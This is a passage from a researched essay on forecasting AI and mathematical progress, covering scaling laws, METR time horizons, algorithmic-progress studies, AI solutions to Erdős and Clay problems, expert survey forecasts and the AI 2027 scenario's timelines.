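The cancelling fails if all the projects depend on the same missing idea or lose their funding in the same year. The records also overrepresent successes, because a technology has a long cost history only if people kept making it. And a product has no cost curve until someone has made it. Data on solar panels could help a forecaster in 2016 estimate their cost in 2030, but no such data existed in 1800 to help anyone forecast the first solar cell.

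### What each kind of evidence can forecast

| Evidence | What it supports | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple discovery | Occurrence forecasts for problems that many people can state and are working on | A date, or a reliable sign beforehand |
| Concept networks | Content forecasts of which known ideas people will combine | New concepts, or which combinations will matter |
| Surprising papers | Rate forecasts of how often unusual work succeeds | Which unusual work to expect |
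| Language models | Content forecasts of some experimental results and of broad research directions | The missing idea |
| Cost trends | Rate forecasts with known margins of error | The first appearance of a technology |

Only the cost trends give useful forecasts of dates, and only for events that depend on the quantity being measured. Farmer and Lafond used cost trends to estimate the chance that solar power would become cheaper than a competing energy source by a given year. Nobody has a comparable measure for P versus NP, because no known quantity rises steadily as mathematicians get closer to a proof. The problem's age and the history of similar problems are still the best guide to when somebody will solve it.

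## Whether AI progress depends on insights or on computing power

Many researchers think that progress in AI, unlike the search for a proof, follows computing power, which developers can measure and plan years ahead. If they are right, forecasters can predict AI progress much as they predict the cost of solar panels, even though nobody can name the next idea. The argument about missing insights limits AI forecasts only to the extent that progress in AI depends on new insights.

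### Extrapolating from computing power

The case for extrapolation rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In the simplest version, a model trained with an amount of computing power C has

loss = E + k/C^α

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and k and α are constants. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, ten times as much computing power removes about 19 percent of the loss above E. An earlier study that they cite found 0.154, which makes it 30 percent. Each further improvement costs more than the last, but the curve is regular enough for developers to train small models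 and predict the loss of much larger ones.

The formula doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. For that, forecasters extrapolate from tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months.

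METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The result therefore does not show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down. METR had also found in March 2026 that its modelling assumptions had raised recent models' values by up to a fifth.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch put the recent trend at about 14 points a year. It also found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so extrapolating the index that spring would have underestimated progress. The acceleration roughly coincided with a new method, training models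 to reason at length before they answer.

### What some researchers think is missing

The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote the best-known defence of relying on computing power, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. But he does not think larger language models are enough. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models imitate what people have written and cannot learn from experience while they work.

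Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, told Patel two months later that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thinks models mainly lack the ability to generalise, since they need far more examples than people do and still fail in ways that people would not. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

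Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, thinks that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan. He wants to build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. In January 2025 he predicted that something else would replace the current approach within three to five years, and in September 2026 he still denied that language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

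Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives weight to both scaling and new insights. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a large part of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected that one or two more breakthroughs were needed, named continual learning and long-term planning as weaknesses of current systems, and thought AGI was five to ten years away.

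Like the people who foresaw television, these researchers mostly describe what a better system would do without explaining how to build it. LeCun has gone further and published a design. If the design works, the insight already exists and the field has yet to recognise it.

Their dates overlap even though they disagree about what is missing. This overlap is weak support for the dates, because they all rely on a sense of how far there is to go. They also have interests in the outcome. Sutskever and LeCun run companies that are betting on new ideas, while the companies that sell large language models benefit if investors believe that scaling is enough. The history of language models is better evidence, because researchers can rerun old methods and measure how much each new idea contributed.

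### How much a few ideas contributed

Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The total would be fairly predictable if it came from thousands of small improvements, because their successes and failures would partly cancel out. But if most of it came from one or two large ideas, progress over the next decade would depend on whether anyone had another.

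Gundlach and colleagues investigated this by removing improvements from a modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing power the model then needed to perform as well as before. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could account for a gain of less than a factor of 100.

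They then compared transformers of increasing size with LSTMs, the networks that read words one after another and dominated the field before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amount of computing power that developers used in 2023, they got a total gain of about 3,360. It breaks down as follows:

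| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, each gain's share of the total is calculated from its logarithm. Without the transformer, eleven years of better methods would have produced less than a tenfold gain.

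The second change began as a correction. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending extra computing power mainly on larger models. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier recommendation was wrong partly because it came from small experiments. Larger and more careful experiments were enough to find the mistake, so this change was closer to what Armstrong and Sotala call grind than to insight.

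Ho and colleagues gave the transformer much less credit, estimating that it accounted for a sevenfold gain, about 20 percent of the total, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups treat scale, since a single number for the transformer's advantage cannot show that the advantage grows with scale.

Both estimates are uncertain. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues scaled had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in a curve's slope into a large one. Few researchers have studied how to tune large LSTMs, so the old method may look worse than it was. The study also leaves a factor of 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' total unexplained. Better data and many small, untested improvements might each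 account for some of that.

If the result is roughly right, it partly supports both sides. One idea mattered more than all the others together, which supports Sutskever and LeCun. But most of that idea's value came from developers using it with more and more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on the small budgets of a university laboratory, better methods might have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only about 20 in all.

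The same result gives another reason people recognise breakthroughs late. A researcher who tests a new design on a small model may see only a modest gain and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers with little computing power could have such an idea for years without knowing its worth.

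### How a smooth trend can hide a missing idea

Steady progress on a graph doesn't imply a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that all use the same design, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Computing power increases from one model to the next at the recent rate of about 4.1 times a year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

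In this example, nobody has a new idea after the first year. All the apparent growth comes from using an old idea at a larger scale, where it helps more. The two growth rates imply that ten times as much computing power makes the advantage over LSTMs about 2.2 times as large. The trend will therefore continue only as long as budgets grow, whether or not researchers discover anything. For it to continue at the recent rate for another ten years, computing power would have to grow more than a millionfold.

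An average can also hide the need for a new idea. Suppose an index is the number of tests, out of 100, that the best model passes. With enough computing power, present methods can pass 80. The other 20 require learning from months of experience, which no present method allows. If the index starts at zero and the best model passes ten more tests each year, the index rises in a straight line for eight years and then stops. In the seventh year, a forecaster looking only at the index would have no reason to expect the rise to stop.

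If somebody finds the missing method in the sixth year, the line may instead continue to 100 without a bend, and a later reader of the graph might conclude that scaling alone was enough. Both the people who extrapolated the line and those who said a new idea was needed would have been right.

A long trend is still some evidence. Language models have kept improving through the arrival of the transformer, the correction of 2022 and the training of models to reason, so a forecaster can reasonably expect researchers to keep finding useful methods for some time. But this base rate comes from very few cases. It supports an estimate for the next two years much better than one for the next twenty, and it can't show that the ideas AGI needs are the kind researchers have been finding.

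### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

The two views become harder to separate once AI systems look for ideas themselves, because computing power is then used for the search as well as the training. Researchers can then also measure how often the search succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures this on 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal.

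Each of five AI models got one attempt at each problem. An attempt ended when the model had proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, used $300 of computing, or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. (Astra in fact received nearly twice the intended budget, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405.)

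Two successes in 68 attempts is a rate of about 3 percent, which makes the expected cost of a solution roughly $10,000. If Bloom had picked another 68 problems in the same way, a forecaster could have expected Astra to solve about two of them, though two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 percent. The people who answered Gasarch's polls had no such rate to use, because they could not attempt P versus NP 68 times and count the successes.

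But she could not use 3 percent as the chance for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom later made more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. It succeeded in all eight new attempts at the two problems it had already solved, each time for less than $300. With a 3 percent chance each time, the probability of eight successes would have been less than one in a trillion. Astra could apparently solve those two problems almost every time it tried, but could hardly ever solve the others at that price.

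Larger budgets helped a little. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

It also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. That is more than four times the estimate from the first run. A forecaster who assumed that ten times the money would bring ten times the solutions would have expected about twenty solutions.

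The total for a new list is also less certain than it looks, because problems can depend on the same missing idea. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single new insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise them.

The success rate also applies only to one model at one time. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called AI breakthroughs in mathematics "real but still fairly uncommon". The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. At the rate AI Impacts found for famous conjectures, mathematicians would have needed about forty years to solve that many. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the September run, in which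 four of the five models scored zero.

### Whether the solutions contain insights

Solving an open problem does not always require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts need time to tell whether a solution contains a new idea, so it was too early to say how much was new in Astra's five solutions.

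Problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931. It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are sets whose largest number is smaller. Bloom found the argument easier to follow after restating it in terms of lattices, a standard subject in mathematics.

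The disproof of problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, is elementary. Erdős and his colleagues had suspected the opposite answer. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought Astra's six disproofs contained three different arguments. If a model can reach an answer by three routes in under a day each, the field probably already had the mathematics it needed, but nobody had tried the right approach.

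A problem may stay open because it needs a concept that nobody has, or because nobody has searched long enough among existing concepts. The two cases look the same to a forecaster, because researchers report seeing no way forward in both. Easier search can partly separate them, because it will solve problems of the second kind first. If so, the remaining problems will be harder on average, and the early success rate will overestimate how often they will be solved.

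The benchmark also starts from questions that Erdős or other mathematicians had already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right statements much harder than proving them. A high score would therefore not show that a system can ask the kind of question that Rescher thinks people in earlier periods lacked the concepts to ask.

### Ten thousand agents and a false rumour

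OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a much larger search. The Clay Institute's question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach an unlimited speed in a finite time. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes the work as follows:

1. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They set a new, unreleased model to work on all six that were still open, along with some easier problems.
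2. Nearly a hundred agents, or copies of the model working together, took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity.
3. The researchers took this as a sign that the Navier–Stokes problem was the most promising. They moved agents to it from the other Clay problems and gave them the new result.
4. They used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them on.
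5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a solution. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes. It came from work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had by then solved a version of the easier question. The false report nevertheless helped lead to a solution, much as Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy helped lead to the chain reaction.

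Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the Clay problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). He said this afterwards, when hindsight bias would have made the success seem more predictable, though a company also has reason to make its own success sound surprising. If he remembered correctly, some of the best-informed people in the world were wrong about what would happen within the week. They then correctly took the result about fluids without viscosity as a sign of what was coming, which counts against premise 4, but it gave them less than two days' notice.

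OpenAI said the search cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. By OpenAI's count, a little over two-fifths of that text went into Navier–Stokes, which comes to about $6.5 million, more than 20,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem. The researchers moved their agents to the problem that was going well, so one solution among six problems does not give a usable success rate at that price.

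### How far anyone has checked the results

The Clay Institute accepts either a proof that the fluid always stays smooth or an example in which it doesn't. OpenAI's example applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it.

After a proof passes in Lean, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and judge whether it matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten earlier results from OpenAI. Caution is reasonable because in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that others had already published.

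In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, far more than the ten results it had published in August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing on average at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. Disclosing the number of problems was an improvement on the August release, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* had criticized because nobody outside the company knew how many problems the model had failed to solve.

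Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, which isn't a success rate like the one for the Erdős problems because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. Nobody outside OpenAI chose the problems or knows how hard they were. OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

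OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The panel of mathematicians that advised the company on the release had not endorsed the results, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports.

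Two more claims followed on 20 November. One was Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The other was a 79-page paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who claim that a fluid can reach unlimited speed even with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times noted that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends. The latest reports put the four main claims at very different stages:

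| Claim | Checks so far | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | A proof in Lean; mathematicians believe that it is correct | An explanation that people can learn from |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Lean proofs for many of them | Independent review of most results |
| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities and rechecked at the University of Waterloo | Publication and an explanation |
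| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | None reported from outside the team | The missing certificate and an outside check |

The Clay Institute's process is slower than any of these checks. Before it considers a prize, the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

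OpenAI's agents also attempted the Riemann hypothesis in September, as one of six problems, and failed, but a proof followed within three months. The later search had a different model and a different guide. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, and by his own account he chose the approach, steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then went well beyond what he could follow. His choice may have been the insight, or it may have been one of many reasonable starting points that a large enough search would have tried anyway. Mathematicians can't tell which until they understand the proof.

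### Whether automated research would speed itself up

If AI systems can find the ideas that improve AI, better systems will find them faster. Whether this feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. In a simple model, computing power is fixed, AI systems do all the research, and a system that is twice as efficient does twice as much research in a year. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

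2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes one year and r is 0.5, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the model gives an unlimited number of doublings within three and a half years. No real system could do that, so something outside the model, such as the time experiments take, would have to slow it first.

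A forecast of self-sustaining progress therefore depends heavily on whether r is above or below one, and the work on algorithmic progress shows why r is hard to measure. In the example of models that share one design, efficiency grew by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers, so the same research effort could give a high r or an r of zero.

The study by Gundlach and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that research would accelerate for long on a fixed amount of computing power. If the most valuable ideas show their benefits only at large scale, AI researchers will need large experiments to find them, and thinking faster won't reduce the computing power those experiments need. But the study covers only the first stage of training, and only up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and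 its findings may not hold there.

Mathematics may be a misleading guide to AI research. When an agent proposes a proof, Lean can usually check it with little computation, so a developer can run thousands of agents and keep the few successes. But testing a new way of training AI models requires training a model, and results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. A system could therefore solve many more of Bloom's 68 problems before it could find an idea as important as the transformer, and its score on those problems would be little help in predicting when it would find one.

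## How well AI researchers have forecast their own field

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell overestimated how much AI would progress in the next ten years. In the 2020s, most forecasters have underestimated its progress, at least on tests. The best-known forecasts, which give dates for human-level AI, can't be scored yet because those dates haven't arrived. But researchers have given dates decades apart in answer to nearly the same question, so it is doubtful that any one date means much.

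### Two questions about the same machines

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented papers at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. According to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 44 years and of full automation of labour within 121 years.

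It makes little sense to expect full automation of occupations later than machines that can do every task, because an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts has asked both questions three more times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the results that October.

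| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2137 | 76 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap need not mean that any one respondent was inconsistent. But Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that has lasted through four surveys. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and presentation may contribute. Before researchers answer the question about occupations, they estimate dates for particular jobs and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Because they have just thought of the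 hardest job they can, they may well give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents got a probability, such as 50 percent, and supplied the year, while others got a number of years and supplied the probability. The second method tends to produce later dates. The method should make little difference if researchers have a settled opinion about when human-level AI will arrive, so many of them probably come up with a date only when asked. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are giving an estimate they cannot make and are influenced by what seems respectable to say.

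In the 2024 survey, asking about tasks rather than occupations changed the forecast date by 56 years, whereas eight years of progress in AI had changed the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence by 19 years. Comparing answers to the same question over time is therefore safer than relying on any single date.

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date came only slightly closer. It then moved 12 years closer in the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts ran fourteen months after the previous one and eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. A year later it moved another five years closer. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise their own forecasts, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year has reason to choose it now. All three revisions brought the date closer, which suggests that researchers adjust too slowly, but three revisions would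 all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

The samples are also imperfect. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and got a response rate of about 10 percent. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make the forecast dates too early. The survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. Their absence would probably make the dates too late.

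Some researchers also expect AGI soon while believing that it requires an insight. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52 percent thought that it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent held both opinions. The poll is small, and some of these respondents may have meant a breakthrough that had already happened.

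### Forecasts that have come due

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI systems, allow a cleaner check because a forecast of a score comes out right or wrong on a known date. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict several scores. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly panel of 339 experts that the institute now runs. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what happened.

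| Forecast made in | Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
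| 2025 | AI completes three-hour tasks in 80% of attempts | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When Steinhardt commissioned the forecasts for MATH, the best system scored about 7 percent. His forecasters expected 52 percent by June 2025, which he found surprisingly high, but Google's Minerva nearly reached that score three years early. The forecasters overestimated progress on another of his questions, about how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

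In the 2022 tournament, AI experts missed the date when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by five years, and superforecasters missed it by ten. On average, the experts gave an 8.6 percent chance of a gold medal by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, which was enough for gold. The experts had therefore given the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, but this doesn't show whether they understood the technology better or were more optimistic about it in general.

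The largest error, measured in years, was in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Clay problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey. But assuming a constant hazard rate, a median of 2054 implies about a 4 percent chance of a solution by September 2026. One event that unlikely should surprise people, but it does not prove that they were badly calibrated.

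The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better on a slightly easier question in 2025. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Clay problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave at most 30 percent, so an observer could have seen wide disagreement even before the result. Todd gave such a solution only a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

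Todd forecast more progress than most of the panel and was still too cautious. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, to be 32 percent at the end of 2026. It was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. One of his mistakes was to think of progress in percentage points. Suppose a system scores 2 percent and six months later scores 4. If it gains another two points every six months, it will score 10 percent after two years, but if it doubles its score every six months, it will score 32. (The doubling has to stop before 100 percent, so this approach also fails eventually.)

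His other mistake explains why the six misses in the table are not independent. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many forecasters did the same, one wrong judgement about the trend would make all their benchmark forecasts too low. The misses on LiveCodeBench Pro, three-hour tasks and perhaps even revenue may therefore count as little more than one miss.

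Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has long argued that AGI may come soon. He does report some that went well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and none has appeared. The typical forecast for the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 was 4 percent, and the actual share was 5.7 percent. Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's performance on tests much more than its effect on the economy.

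### Forecasts that ran too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026 they estimated that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. By August, Todd reports, they put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of that speed. At 80 percent, an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would happen after 25 months, so the forecast was too fast, but not by a wide margin. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

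Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their assessment again in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November.

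When a model gives an outcome such a low probability and a rough measurement then suggests it happened, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model, though they could not find where it went wrong.

They now think an AI that outperforms a company's whole team of human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomes the change but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. It is too early to tell whether these forecasts are right.

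An earlier revision shows that a forecaster's sense of how close a goal is can affect even a detailed model. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over programming when it can complete tasks of a certain length in 80 percent of its attempts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had reduced the required length from three years of human work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by more than six months. His other revisions rested on new measurements, such as a shorter estimated doubling time, but this one rested on his feeling that the goal was closer than he had thought.

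Other measurements suggest that the progress forecast in *AI 2027* is still too fast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80 percent success. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. METR's report measured progress mostly by scores on well-specified tests. AI could be improving quickly on such tests but slowly on untidy research, in which case the scenario would underestimate progress on the tests and overestimate it on research.

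Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict events, have also moved later. On 26 July 2026 the median date for "weakly general AI", based on forecasts from about 1,800 people, was 23 August 2028, later than in 2025. The median for a more demanding question about general AI was October 2032. Both questions are still open.

The median date in a forecast can move later even when AI progresses as expected. Suppose forecasters give an event an even chance of happening within two years and assume a constant hazard rate. There is a 71 percent chance that the first year will pass without the event, and if it does, they should move the median a year later. The conditions for "weakly general AI" are also unusual. A single system must pass a conversation test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, do well on Winograd schemas and the mathematics section of an American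 university entrance test, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Few developers have any reason to attempt all of that with one system, so a lack of attempts may explain part of the delay.

### What laboratory staff could see

Researchers who work on unreleased models have evidence that nobody else has. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to eighteen.

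The forecasters look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger than in Todd's assessment. Of five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The four failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The two assessments can be compatible, because if a company leader expected an event in six months and it took twelve, that is a failure in the Ledger but only a small error for Todd. The Ledger also selects the "loudest" predictions, and bold predictions attract attention because they are unlikely.

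Company leaders and the panel's experts answered different questions, so neither list allows a fair comparison between them. But insiders should do well over short periods. If a company finishes a model six months before releasing it, its staff can predict much of the next six months of public progress from results they already have. Beyond that, they have to forecast like everyone else, though they still know more about planned spending and which experiments have failed.

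Secrecy may lengthen this head start. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading companies in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders who extrapolate from released models will fall further behind, even if their methods are sound.

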